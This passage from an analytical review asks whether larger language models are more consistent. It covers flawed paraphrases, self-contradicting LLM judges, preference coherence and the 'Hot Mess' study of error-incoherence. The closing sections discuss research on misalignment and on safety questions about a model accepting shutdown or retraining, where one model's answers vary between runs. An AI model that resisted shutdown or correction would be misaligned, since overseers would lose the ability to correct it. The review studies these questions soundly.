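Faulty paraphrases also make models look inconsistent. Adding an insult to the end of a question, for example, hardly counts as paraphrasing it. Some of the templates used by Hua and colleagues are debatable too. One introduces every NarrativeQA story as a mystery or thriller, regardless of its genre, and a multiple-choice template asks which answer the model prefers.

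The clearest example of a faulty paraphrase comes from *JudgeSense*, a benchmark for LLM judges by Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026). In an earlier version, which they withdrew, most templates asked whether a text was accurate, but one asked whether it contained errors. "Yes" therefore meant opposite things, and a judge that answered both correctly appeared to contradict itself. The apparent rate of contradiction was nearly the same for every judge, which is how they identified the template as the cause.

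In other studies, if rewording seems to affect every model equally, whatever its ability, errors in the paraphrases are a likely cause. Such errors also make models of different sizes look more alike, as they probably did for the Qwen3 models on GSM8K.

Checking paraphrases remains difficult. The rebuilt JudgeSense uses 40 pairs of instructions, and an automatic audit confirms that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers and that "yes" means the same thing in both. No independent person or model has checked whether both instructions call for the same judgement. Faghih and colleagues had people check a sample of their paraphrases, so their results are more convincing on this point.

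### Judges that contradict themselves

An LLM judge can remove the variation caused by rigid grading rules, but it brings in its own inconsistency. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues present their study partly as a reply to Hua and colleagues. They gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two replies. Each judge saw each item under two wordings of the instructions, and again under identical wording. The effect of rewording is the disagreement beyond what the judge shows when the wording stays the same.

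Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points on coherence, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on the choice of reply and 3.4 on relevance. These averages leave out cases where a judge agreed with itself on fewer than 90% of identical prompts. Much of the effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to shift its verdict slightly. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low, the drop shrank to 7.4 points. After they allowed for the similarity of judges from the same developer, only the drops for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful.

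None of this overturns the result of Hua and colleagues, whose judge had an easier task. It only had to compare each response with the correct answer it was given, whereas a JudgeSense judge must determine whether a statement is true without a reference answer. Hua and colleagues also kept the judge's instructions essentially fixed within each benchmark, so a judge's sensitivity to the wording of its instructions couldn't make one template score higher than another.

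Even so, their results contain some judge error. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash had a standard deviation across templates of 2.0 points when Gemini was the judge and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini was. If both judges graded the same replies, most of the variation under the Gemini judge came from its grading.

Small grading error rates affect measured disagreement between templates more than they affect scores. Suppose a judge randomly misgrades 1% of replies. If a model answers a question correctly under all 12 templates, the chance that the judge marks at least one reply wrong is $1-0.99^{12}$, or 11%, and the model would then look inconsistent on that question. The same random errors would move the score on a 1,000-question test by only about 0.3 points from one template to the next.

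Judges are much less consistent when the choice is close. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times each. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. At temperature 0, this fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

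The sample is small. Yagubyan also deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so the rates would probably be lower in a typical evaluation. The order of the two answers varied at random between trials, so some of the apparent inconsistency may be due to order. The results apply mainly to judging open-ended requests, which have no correct answer to compare with, and much less to checking a reply against a known answer.

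### Are larger judges steadier?

JudgeSense includes three sizes of Qwen3, all at temperature zero. In this table, the first figure in each cell is how often the judge gave the same verdict when the instructions were identical, and the second is how often it did so when they were reworded:

| Task | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 91.2% / 85.2% | 93.0% / 88.8% | 99.6% / 95.2% |
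| Coherence | 72.8% / 56.0% | 78.0% / 57.6% | 97.6% / 70.4% |
| Relevance | 90.8% / 87.0% | 96.0% / 93.2% | 99.2% / 95.2% |
| Better reply | 82.7% / 76.9% | 91.2% / 86.9% | 99.6% / 95.4% |

Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that parameter count doesn't predict stability, although every figure in the table rises with size. They base this on the gap between how often a judge agrees with itself when the wording stays the same and when it changes. That gap doesn't shrink steadily with size, and on coherence it grows from 17 points to 27. The smallest judge has a small gap partly because it already disagrees with itself so often under the same wording that there is less agreement for rewording to reduce. Someone choosing a judge from this family should still prefer the largest, since its verdicts are the most likely to stay the same whether or not the wording changes.

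Llama judges show a similar but less clear pattern. Llama 3.3 70B gave the same verdict under rewording more often than Llama 3 8B on three of the four tasks, and about as often on relevance. The two models come from different generations, so the difference may not be due to size.

### What this does to claims about size

If smaller models break answer formats more often, rigid grading will make them look more sensitive to the prompt than they are, and so exaggerate the benefit of size. Hua and colleagues can't test this, because their open models are all about the same size. The other studies offer some support. When the task was to choose the better reply, the grading program couldn't read 11.2% of the Qwen3 judge's verdicts at 8 billion parameters, 6.4% at 14 billion and none at 32 billion. JudgeSense counts an unreadable verdict as disagreement, which could account for most of the smallest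 judge's inconsistency on that task. It can't explain the coherence results, where fewer than 1% of the verdicts were unreadable.

The experiment with added words includes two sizes of Qwen2.5. With one-token answers, accuracy fell by an average of 3.4 points across the five kinds of word for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the larger model looked slightly steadier. With free answers, the falls were 0.9 and 1.6 points, so the smaller model looked steadier. These differences are small and come from one pair of models, but their direction is what one would expect if the one-token restriction had penalized the smaller model.

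Larger models don't always follow formats better, though. On the relevance task in JudgeSense, 5.8% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts were unreadable, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3 8B and 22% for Claude Sonnet, a commercial model that is probably much larger than either. The idea that rigid grading generally favours larger models is therefore only an inference. It fits the Qwen families, but a model's formatting habits seem to matter at least as much as its size.

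Measures based on likelihood, such as the POSIX index, could be biased against larger models. If a new prompt requires a different form of answer, a model that follows instructions closely will assign a very low probability to its old reply, even though it would still choose the same option. This may partly explain why new templates affected the larger Llama-2 models slightly more than the smaller ones on MMLU.

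Findings about format are the most exposed to grading errors, because changing a prompt's format changes the form of the reply more often than other changes do. To find out whether larger models are really more consistent, a tester could grade every reply by two methods and report, for each model size, how many replies neither method could parse.

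## Are larger models steadier on questions that have no single correct answer?

More capable models seem to state steadier preferences when they have to choose between two fixed options. There is little evidence about how size affects consistency in open-ended writing, where the training a model gets after it learns to predict text probably matters more.

Questions with no single correct answer largely separate consistency from accuracy. Whether euthanasia should be legal, for example, has no correct answer, so a model's answers can't become more consistent merely because they become more accurate. Consistency can still rise for reasons unrelated to the model's opinions. A model that says "yes" to 95% of questions will give matching answers to two unrelated questions about 90% of the time, and one that always picks option A will agree with itself every time without expressing an opinion.

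### Opinions on controversial topics

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used GPT-4 to write questions on topics that were controversial or uncontroversial in the United States, China, Germany and Japan. The set has 3,793 questions on 180 topics, or about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics if translations are counted. They compared a model's answers across paraphrases of a question, related questions on one topic, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions.

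For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability a model gave to each option. If $P_1,\dots,P_n$ are these distributions for $n$ versions of a question, the inconsistency score is

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{JS}(C,P_i),$$

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence and $C$ is the distribution that lies closest to all of them on average. The score is 0 if the probabilities never change. Moore and colleagues give the maximum for two options as about 0.46, which matches the square root of the divergence and not the divergence itself. The published scores are therefore probably square roots, and a statement such as "60% more inconsistent" depends on that choice.

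Like the POSIX index, the score penalizes reversals more when the model is confident. It is about 0.04 if rewording the question moves the probability of "yes" from 45% to 55%, and about 0.38 if the probability moves from 5% to 95%. An undecided model can therefore look very consistent even when its more likely answer changes.

Llama 3 70B had an average inconsistency score of 0.19 across related questions on the American topics, compared with 0.29 for 84 human participants. But people gave only yes-or-no answers, so any change of mind counted in full, and the gap narrows when both groups are scored the same way. Even so, large models were not obviously less consistent than people.

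On topics that GPT-4 labelled uncontroversial, such as Thanksgiving, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions as on controversial ones. GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. Part of the gap between uncontroversial and controversial topics may come from how GPT-4 wrote the questions. "Yes" meant support for the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial American questions but only 65% of the controversial ones, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would look much steadier on the uncontroversial topics. That tendency can't explain the smaller differences in consistency across paraphrases, because "yes" means the same thing in each paraphrase. The labels are also rough, since human raters considered 46% of the "uncontroversial" topics controversial.

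The study by Moore and colleagues provides little evidence about size. They largely set aside models with fewer than 34 billion parameters because many of them struggled with the multiple-choice format, and they state that they did not investigate whether the findings hold across scales. Stanford HAI's news article *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) reports that the largest models were more consistent than smaller, older ones, but the study doesn't support treating this as a finding about scale.

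### Ambiguous number sequences

The sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8 if each number doubles, or with 7 if the gaps grow by one. Both answers are fine, but someone who continues with 8 shouldn't explain the sequence by the growing gaps. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models avoid this kind of mismatch, using sequences of two to four numbers. They asked a model for the next number in one prompt and for the rule, written as a short piece of code, in another. The two answers counted as consistent if the rule produced both the original sequence and the model's next number.

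The experiment used three OpenAI models at temperature zero. The table's baseline is the consistency expected if a model with the same accuracy chose its number and its rule independently.

| Model | Consistent | Baseline | Correct rule on unambiguous sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 67% | 9% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75% | 10% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 15% | 59% |

Consistency rose with capability and stayed far above the baseline. But the measure also depends on accuracy, because a rule that doesn't fit the original sequence counts as inconsistent. A model that is bad at writing rules will score badly even if it always continues the sequence the same way. When Bartsch and colleagues repeated the test with binary numbers, which are harder for the models, consistency again closely followed the share of correct rules. Better models gave explanations that matched their answers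 more often, but much of the gain could come from being better at arithmetic.

The steadiness is also partly due to running the models at temperature zero. Bartsch and colleagues could inspect the token probabilities of only one of these models, text-davinci-003. It nearly always ranked the other valid continuations above every wrong one, so sampling at a higher temperature would sometimes have produced them. All three models are long out of date, and OpenAI changed their training as well as possibly their size.

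### Do preferences become more coherent?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the strongest claim for scale. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which they preferred, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and, for most experiments, ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1.

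They then tested whether one ranking could account for all of a model's choices. Each outcome $x$ gets an average value $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$. To compare $x$ with $y$, they divide the gap in average value by the combined spread:

$$z=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}.$$

The cumulative normal distribution then converts $z$ into the chance that the model prefers $x$, which is 50% when $z$ is 0 and about 98% when $z$ is 2. The model should therefore make nearly the same choice every time when two outcomes are far apart in value, and vary more when they are close. The fitted values predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. These models were also more decisive and produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $w$ and $w$ to $x$. For the largest models, the chance of a cycle was below 1%.

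Fewer cycles need not mean a more logical set of values. Suppose a model has a perfectly good ranking of three outcomes but follows it in each comparison only with probability $p$. The chance of a cycle is then

$$p^2(1-p)+p(1-p)^2=p(1-p),$$

which is the same as the variance between runs. It is 9% if $p$ is 0.9 and 1% if $p$ is 0.99. A larger model could therefore have far fewer cycles than a smaller one with the same ranking, just because it follows the ranking more reliably. The low rate does show that the largest models have both a ranking and fairly steady answers, since a model that had picked a random winner for each pair and stuck to it would produce cycles a quarter of the time.

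Measured coherence also depends on how the order of the options is handled. Some models keep answering "A" when the two outcomes swap places. Averaging over both orders turns this into a 50–50 split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. GPT-4o's answers fit that interpretation. It answered "A" in both orders when the choice was between a car and $3,000, but always took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. The researchers also show that averaging makes the fitted values predict choices better. But averaging would help in the same way if answering "A" were a meaningless habit, which seems at least as likely as indifference for a very small model. The habit becomes rarer as models improve, so some of the apparent gain in coherence may come from models learning to answer the question instead of repeating a letter.

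Their main comparisons also plot coherence against scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, rather than parameter count. The models include several families at different sizes, but they also differ in generation and training method. They tested the effect of rewording, translation and option labels only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The rankings held up well in both, but results from two models can't show a trend with size.

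### The same model with a "no preference" option

One of the most quoted results from that paper is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers inferred this from many forced choices. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option for every pair.

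The two results are compatible. GPT-4o was as consistent as possible on the five-point scale, and on the four-point scale it showed a tendency that it doesn't show when it can decline. Khan and colleagues have shown that a steady pattern of choices in one format is weak evidence of a value that the model would act on in another. They haven't shown that the original calculation was wrong, because they averaged ratings and did not recompute the exchange rates. A forced choice might still matter in practice if someone built a system that made the model rank people.

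Format had large effects in their other tests, which covered five leading models, including Llama 3.1 405B. On 180 questions from international opinion surveys, reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number often moved the answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries. In a separate test with pairs of job applicants' cover letters, asking for a rationale before the rating significantly changed the preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. This matters for reasoning models because they always write something before they answer.

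Khan and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes, so larger models could still be less sensitive to format than smaller ones. But format still affected very large models. None of these four experiments on values and ambiguity includes the reasoning models that people mostly use in 2026, so the trend Mazeika and colleagues found may not carry over to them.

### Variety in open-ended writing

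Variety can be desirable in opinions as well as in creative work. Jared Moore told Stanford HAI, "Often, we don't want perfect consistency," and would rather have models represent a range of views on disputed questions.

The most recent measurements come from Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. In December 2025 they asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to list creative uses for a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and ran each one 100 times on every model, at the developers' default settings. A program scored each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores within each list. They also counted the ideas. The variation between lists divided up as follows:

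| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs of one prompt on one model | 10.6% | 33.7% |

(The 10.8% is the remainder after the three shares that the paper reports.)

The 36.4% doesn't measure prompt sensitivity in the usual sense, because several prompts asked for different things. One told the model it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. Those prompts raised originality, while rewording the prompt, reordering its information and adding random typos made little difference. The quality of these models' ideas was therefore fairly steady under small changes of wording.

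The 10.6% is also lower than it would be for single ideas, because the lists averaged about 48 ideas and an average of 48 scores varies much less from run to run than a single score. This favours models that write long lists. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 produced more than 150 ideas at a time and Gemini 3 Pro about 14, so Gemini's average would look less steady even if the three models' individual ideas varied equally.

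Models differed widely in how often they repeated themselves. Gemma 3 27B repeated earlier phrases in 64% of its output, while 99.5% of GPT-5.1's ideas were unique. We can't tell whether size explains the gap, because OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5.1 and the two models also differ in training and default settings. The test also compared exact strings of text, so two differently worded descriptions of the same flowerpot would count as different ideas. When a prompt banned titles and colons, the share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points. Haase and colleagues conclude that the ban narrowed the range of ideas, but part of the drop may have come from losing decorative headings that made similar ideas look distinct.

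All of this evidence comes from one kind of task and one object, a plastic bottle. A bottle has few obvious uses, so repetition might be less common in stories or essays.

### Is it size or later training?

The best comparison at a fixed size is between two Qwen3 models with 235 billion parameters, only one of which reasons before it answers. The reasoning model's ideas were slightly more original, by 0.12 points on the five-point scale, but it produced 30 ideas per list, compared with 48 for the other model. Training can therefore change both the quality and the number of ideas without adding parameters. Haase and colleagues also cite earlier studies, including West and Potts (2025), in which base models wrote more varied text than models trained to follow instructions.

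In most of the comparisons by Moore and colleagues, base models gave more consistent opinions than the versions trained as assistants. Llama 3's base version averaged 0.12 across related questions, compared with 0.19 for the assistant, where a lower score means more consistent answers. But when Pinhanez and colleagues repeated identical multiple-choice questions, instruction training made the small Llama 3 much steadier.

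A single effect could explain all of these results. If later training concentrates a model's probability on fewer replies, the model will repeat its answer more often when given the same prompt, and its writing will be less varied. When rewording the prompt does change its answer, the probabilities will also shift further, which raises the score that Moore and colleagues use. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which measured all three in the same models.

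Size may still contribute. A larger model might respond more strongly to the same later training. That would fit the rise in decisiveness that Mazeika and colleagues found, since every model on their list was a chat model. Separating the effects of size and later training would require testing base and chat versions at several sizes, with the same temperature, on both opinion questions and writing tasks.

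Different models may also be growing more alike. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences, and suggest that overlapping training text is the reason. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes the same problem in open-ended replies, where models repeat one another as well as themselves. The large differences between models in the bottle experiment don't contradict this, because they concern how original the lists were, not whether they shared ideas. If models share a preference, asking a second one is a poor check on the first, however steady each is.

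## When larger models fail, are their failures more erratic?

On the hardest questions, larger models' failures seem slightly more erratic, in that more of their error comes from variation between runs. On easy questions, the opposite is true. But this measure also tends to rise when a model succeeds more often, so it is a poor guide to how erratic a model is.

Most of the evidence comes from research done in summer 2025 as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). *The Hot Mess of AI* examines how extremely capable AI systems will fail. They may be misaligned and steadily pursue a goal their developers didn't intend, or they may be a "hot mess" whose mistakes don't serve any goal.

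### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a river is 100 kilometres long and a model's estimates of its length average 110 over many runs. The model's bias is 10 kilometres, which is the part of the error that recurs in every run. Its variance is the average squared distance between its estimates and 110. The average squared error is then

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance},$$

and error-incoherence is the share of it that is variance:

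$$\text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}.$$

This measure is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues divide the summed variance across all questions by the total error.

In statistics, variance in this formula usually means how much a model's predictions would change if it were retrained on different data. Here the model stays fixed, and variance means how much its outputs differ between runs. On the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU, the researchers also changed the solved examples in the prompt. They drew ten sets of examples and ran each question three times with each set, for 30 samples per question. Variance on these tests therefore reflects both how much outputs differ when the same prompt is repeated and how much they change with the examples. On the coding and safety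 tests, the researchers only repeated the same prompt.

### The ratio can rise because a model improves

Take a task that a model gets right with probability $p$, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. The target is 1 and the average score is $p$, so the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$. The variance is $p(1-p)$, as for any right-or-wrong outcome. The ratio is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2+p(1-p)}=p.$$

Error-incoherence on such a task is exactly the success rate. Hägele and colleagues don't point this out, but it follows from their definition:

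| Success rate | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The model in the last row almost never fails, and its results vary far less than those of the model in the second row, but its error-incoherence is nearly twice as high.

With several wrong options, it also matters whether the model keeps choosing the same wrong one. Let $d$ be the chance that two of its wrong answers to a question differ. If the model answers with a letter and the error is a squared distance, the ratio becomes

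$$p+\frac{(1-p)\,d}{2}.$$

If all of the model's wrong answers fall on one option, $d$ is 0 and the ratio is $p$ again. If they are spread evenly over three options, the ratio still rises with the success rate, from 0.33 for a model that is never right to 0.67 for one that is right half the time.

The main results for multiple-choice questions use a different version, based on logarithms of probabilities. When a model answers with a single letter and its most common answer is right, this version counts nearly all the error on that question as variance, whether the model gives the right answer 60% or 99% of the time. Hägele and colleagues also tried the squared version and found similar trends.

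For a whole test of right-or-wrong tasks, the ratio has a simple meaning. Pick one of the model's failures at random and run that task again. Error-incoherence is the chance that the second run succeeds. It is 0 for the steady 50% model from the start of this discussion of consistency and 0.5 for the erratic one. In terms of accuracy $P$ and the chance-corrected agreement $\kappa$, it equals

$$P(1-\kappa).$$

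If accuracy doubles and kappa stays the same, error-incoherence doubles too. With kappa at its reference value of 0.5, error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.4 when accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, even though the model is no less consistent than expected from its accuracy.

Improvement can also lower the ratio over a whole test, because the failures that remain may be the stubborn ones. These invented groups of ten questions show both directions:

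| | Always right | Right half the time | Never right | Accuracy | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, small model | 5 | 4 | 1 | 70% | 0.33 |
| Easy, large model | 8 | 1 | 1 | 85% | 0.17 |
| Hard, small model | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10% | 0.06 |
| Hard, large model | 1 | 6 | 3 | 40% | 0.25 |

The large model reliably answers most of the easy questions that the small model got right only some of the time. Its remaining failures on the easy questions include one it never gets right, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. It also sometimes solves hard problems that the small model always failed.

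### Size and difficulty in Qwen3

Hägele and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, in reasoning mode, on 5,700 MMLU questions. They sorted the questions into equal groups by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them. Accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning, so they used length as a stand-in for difficulty.

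Accuracy rose with model size in every group, and fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance shrank much more slowly on the harder questions. Larger models therefore had less total error on the hardest questions, but variance made up a larger share of it.

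The invented example shows that greater ability alone could produce this result, without large models getting worse at hard problems. The result may even be good for a user who can check the answer and try again.

The reported pattern may also come partly from grouping the questions by how long the largest model in the comparison reasoned about them. Longer reasoning goes with higher error-incoherence in all these models, so this grouping should make the largest model in particular look more incoherent on the long-reasoning group and less incoherent on the short-reasoning group. The effect may be small, because reasoning lengths correlate well between model sizes.

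Another result from the same paper suggests that model size has little effect on error-incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues plotted error-incoherence against reasoning length on GPQA, the levels and slopes were nearly identical for all sizes of Qwen3, even though the larger models were more accurate. In a fitted statistical model, reasoning length also predicted error-incoherence much better than size did.

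The researchers repeated the analysis by model size with two families that have no reasoning mode, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, prompting them to write out their reasoning. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, except for Llama 3 on MMLU. But when the grading program couldn't read an answer, the researchers recorded equal probabilities for all the options. A model that always broke the format would therefore be recorded as making the same prediction every time, and all its error would count as bias. If the smaller models broke the format more often, this could make them look more consistent than they were.

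RobertM (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the paper's abstract highlights the settings in which larger models are more incoherent, even though error-incoherence stayed the same or fell in most of the experiments on size. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. RobertM regards the upward slopes for Qwen3 as noise.

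Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the balance of evidence depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that incoherence increases robustly with intelligence in two of the three main settings. Those two settings are a toy optimizer and a survey of people, and neither tests language models on ordinary tasks. Overall, he concludes only that the relationship is complex and that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less incoherent. The Qwen3 results support this conclusion.

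### A toy optimizer and a survey

An optimizer is a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate one. The function had four variables and the shape of a long, narrow bowl:

$$f(x)=\tfrac12(x-b)^{\mathsf T}A(x-b),$$

with its lowest point at $b$. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 example paths, written out as strings of digits. In the test, each model started from 4,096 different points and took 2,048 steps from each, building on its own output.

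Larger models copied the next step better, and bias fell much faster than variance as size grew. The smallest models followed the right path for a while and then got stuck. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

This is hard to apply to consistency because the variance measures the scatter between end points from different starting points, not between repeated runs. The models always chose the most likely token, so each starting point led to the same end point every time.

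The optimizer they copied also took steps of a fixed length, 0.005, so it couldn't settle at the minimum and would have kept stepping back and forth across it. If the starting points surround the minimum evenly, the end points should scatter on all sides of it and average out close to it. A perfect copy would then have almost no bias, and nearly all its remaining error would be variance. So the ratio would probably rise as the imitation improved, regardless of what the models had learned about objectives.

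RobertM makes a different objection to this experiment, arguing that the small models had a high bias because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing some other goal, so their bias is a poor stand-in for misalignment. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he didn't follow the distinction between lacking an ability and having a tendency, and that measured trends in small systems have often predicted the behaviour of large ones. That is a reasonable defence of toy experiments in general, but it doesn't help much if the trend here comes partly from the choice of a fixed step.

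The survey comes from a 2023 blog post by Sohl-Dickstein. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. The entities that one group considered more intelligent were the ones the other group considered less coherent.

*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a response to that post, describes the survey as one he sent to his friends and finds the argument built on it weak. The bigger problem is that the raters judged how well an entity's behaviour fits the pursuit of a single fixed goal. A large company with dozens of aims would score badly even if it responded to each situation the same way every time. The survey shows how 11 people think about intelligence, but it has no bearing on variation between runs.

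### Longer reasoning goes with more variable failures

The better-supported finding is that every model Hägele and colleagues tested had higher error-incoherence on the questions it reasoned about for longer. Besides Qwen3, they tested three reasoning models that newer ones have since overtaken, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. In the main GPQA results, these three stated a probability for each option instead of choosing one, so they could express doubt without changing their answers from run to run.

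The link between accuracy and error-incoherence doesn't explain this result as easily. Models were less accurate on the questions with long reasoning. If kappa stayed fixed at 0.5, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 50% would lower error-incoherence from 0.4 to 0.25, but error-incoherence rose on these questions. This suggests that answers to them are less consistent than accuracy alone would predict, though the comparison is only approximate because kappa here treats all wrong answers as the same.

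A model's mistakes are less repeatable on questions near the limit of its ability, which the researchers acknowledge is unsurprising. On easy questions it rarely fails, and when it does, the cause is often a fixed misconception.

The coding test was SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported problems in real software. Each model attempted each of the 500 tasks 30 times, and the researchers recorded which unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) passed after each attempt. Error-incoherence rose with the number of actions. It started highest for o4-mini and lowest for o3-mini, which had the steepest rise.

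For a single unit test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a test that passes in 27 of 30 runs has an error-incoherence of 0.9. This may explain some of the steep rise for o3-mini, because its score, unlike the other models' scores, went up with the number of actions. Hägele and colleagues suggest that o3-mini does badly overall but better when it engages more with a task.

The safety questions cover topics such as whether a model would accept being shut down or having its training objective changed. Here too, error-incoherence usually rose with the length of reasoning, measured against the answer labeled as aligned in the question set. The published plots for the multiple-choice version leave out the sets of questions that showed no noticeable trend, so they probably make the pattern look more general than it is. In the paper's example, Sonnet 4 switches in almost every sample between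 two answers about being disconnected, but the researchers chose that question because its variance was among the highest.

They also asked the safety questions without answer options. They converted each free-form reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far the replies lay from their average. The spread generally grew with longer reasoning. This version has no target to measure bias against, so the result shows variation but not what share of the error it makes up.

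### Does the length itself cause the variation?

Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain this. Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by splitting the samples for each GPQA question at the median length, so that the shorter and longer halves covered the same questions. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one. The same was true on SWE-bench when they split the runs at the median number of actions.

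This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, and greater success can't explain the higher ratio because accuracy hardly changed. But that doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes a model erratic. One published objection is that short arguments may be able to support only a few answers to a question, while long ones can support many. On a physics problem, for example, short attempts might all use the same textbook formula, while longer ones involve assumptions that plausibly lead to several different answers. Long attempts would then disagree more because of the question, whichever model made them.

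A model might also reason at length because it is stuck. The length would then result from whatever makes the answer uncertain on that run.

The best way to test whether long reasoning itself causes error-incoherence would be to change the amount of reasoning directly. The researchers came close to this by varying the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. OpenAI's models had low, medium and high settings, and Sonnet 4 had budgets from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. On GPQA, larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model but Sonnet 4. If long reasoning were the cause, error-incoherence should have risen instead. Higher accuracy alone also tends to raise error-incoherence, so the drop is more impressive than its size suggests.

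The comparison isn't perfect, since developers don't publish how reasoning budgets work, and a larger budget may change more than length. Hägele and colleagues think a larger budget may also give a model more opportunity to correct its mistakes. To look for signs of this, they counted how often the Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning, a word that often marks a change of mind. On GPQA, the count had no clear relationship with error-incoherence. On MMLU, more frequent use of the word went with higher error-incoherence, which fits the idea that a model hesitates when it is uncertain.

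Users of a reasoning model can therefore treat an unusually long attempt as a warning that another run may come out differently, but it isn't a good reason to choose a smaller reasoning budget.

### Averaging removes variance but leaves bias

The other remedy they tested was to combine several answers. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities over groups of $E$ answers, with $E$ up to 32. As statistical theory predicts for independent answers, the variance fell in proportion to $1/E$ and the bias stayed the same. If $B^2$ is the squared bias and $V$ the variance of a single answer, error-incoherence after averaging is

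$$\frac{V/E}{B^2+V/E}=\frac{V}{V+E\,B^2}.$$

If bias and variance start out equal, averaging four answers lowers the ratio of variance to total error from 0.5 to 0.2, and averaging 32 lowers it to 0.03. But even with 32 answers, total error falls by just under half, because averaging doesn't reduce recurring mistakes.

Choosing the most common answer can lower accuracy on some questions. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote over 31 runs is right only about 13% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, the vote is right about 87% of the time. Voting makes the results much more consistent in both cases but improves accuracy only in the second.

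Averaging is also of limited use to agents. As Hägele and colleagues note, an agent that has deleted a file or sent a payment usually can't go back and repeat the step. It could still generate several plans and vote among them before acting.

### What this implies for misalignment

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In the blog post accompanying their paper, they give the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

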